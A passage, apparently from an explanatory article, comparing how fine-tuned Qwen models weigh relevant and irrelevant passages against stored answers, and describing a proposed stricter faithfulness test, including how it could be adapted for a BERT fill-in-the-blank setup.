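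No remedy was best for every kind of text. With Wikipedia passages, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B followed relevant passages 74% of the time, but kept its original answer only 46% of the time when the passage was irrelevant. A smaller Qwen model that first checked whether the passage was relevant scored 59% and 73% respectively on these two measures. The benchmark counts following a contradictory passage as correct, so its scores don't penalise a model for following a false one.

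*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which pairs each question with a passage that supports the answer and a nearly identical one in which the key information has changed. A model should answer when given the first passage and decline when given the second. If it gives the original answer both times, it may be using memory. BERT can't decline to fill a blank, but a researcher could adapt the test by changing the first sentence to say that Ana once visited the US Congress. If the corrected model still gives "congress" a much higher probability than "parliament", the correction has taught it to follow a nearby word rather than the stated fact.
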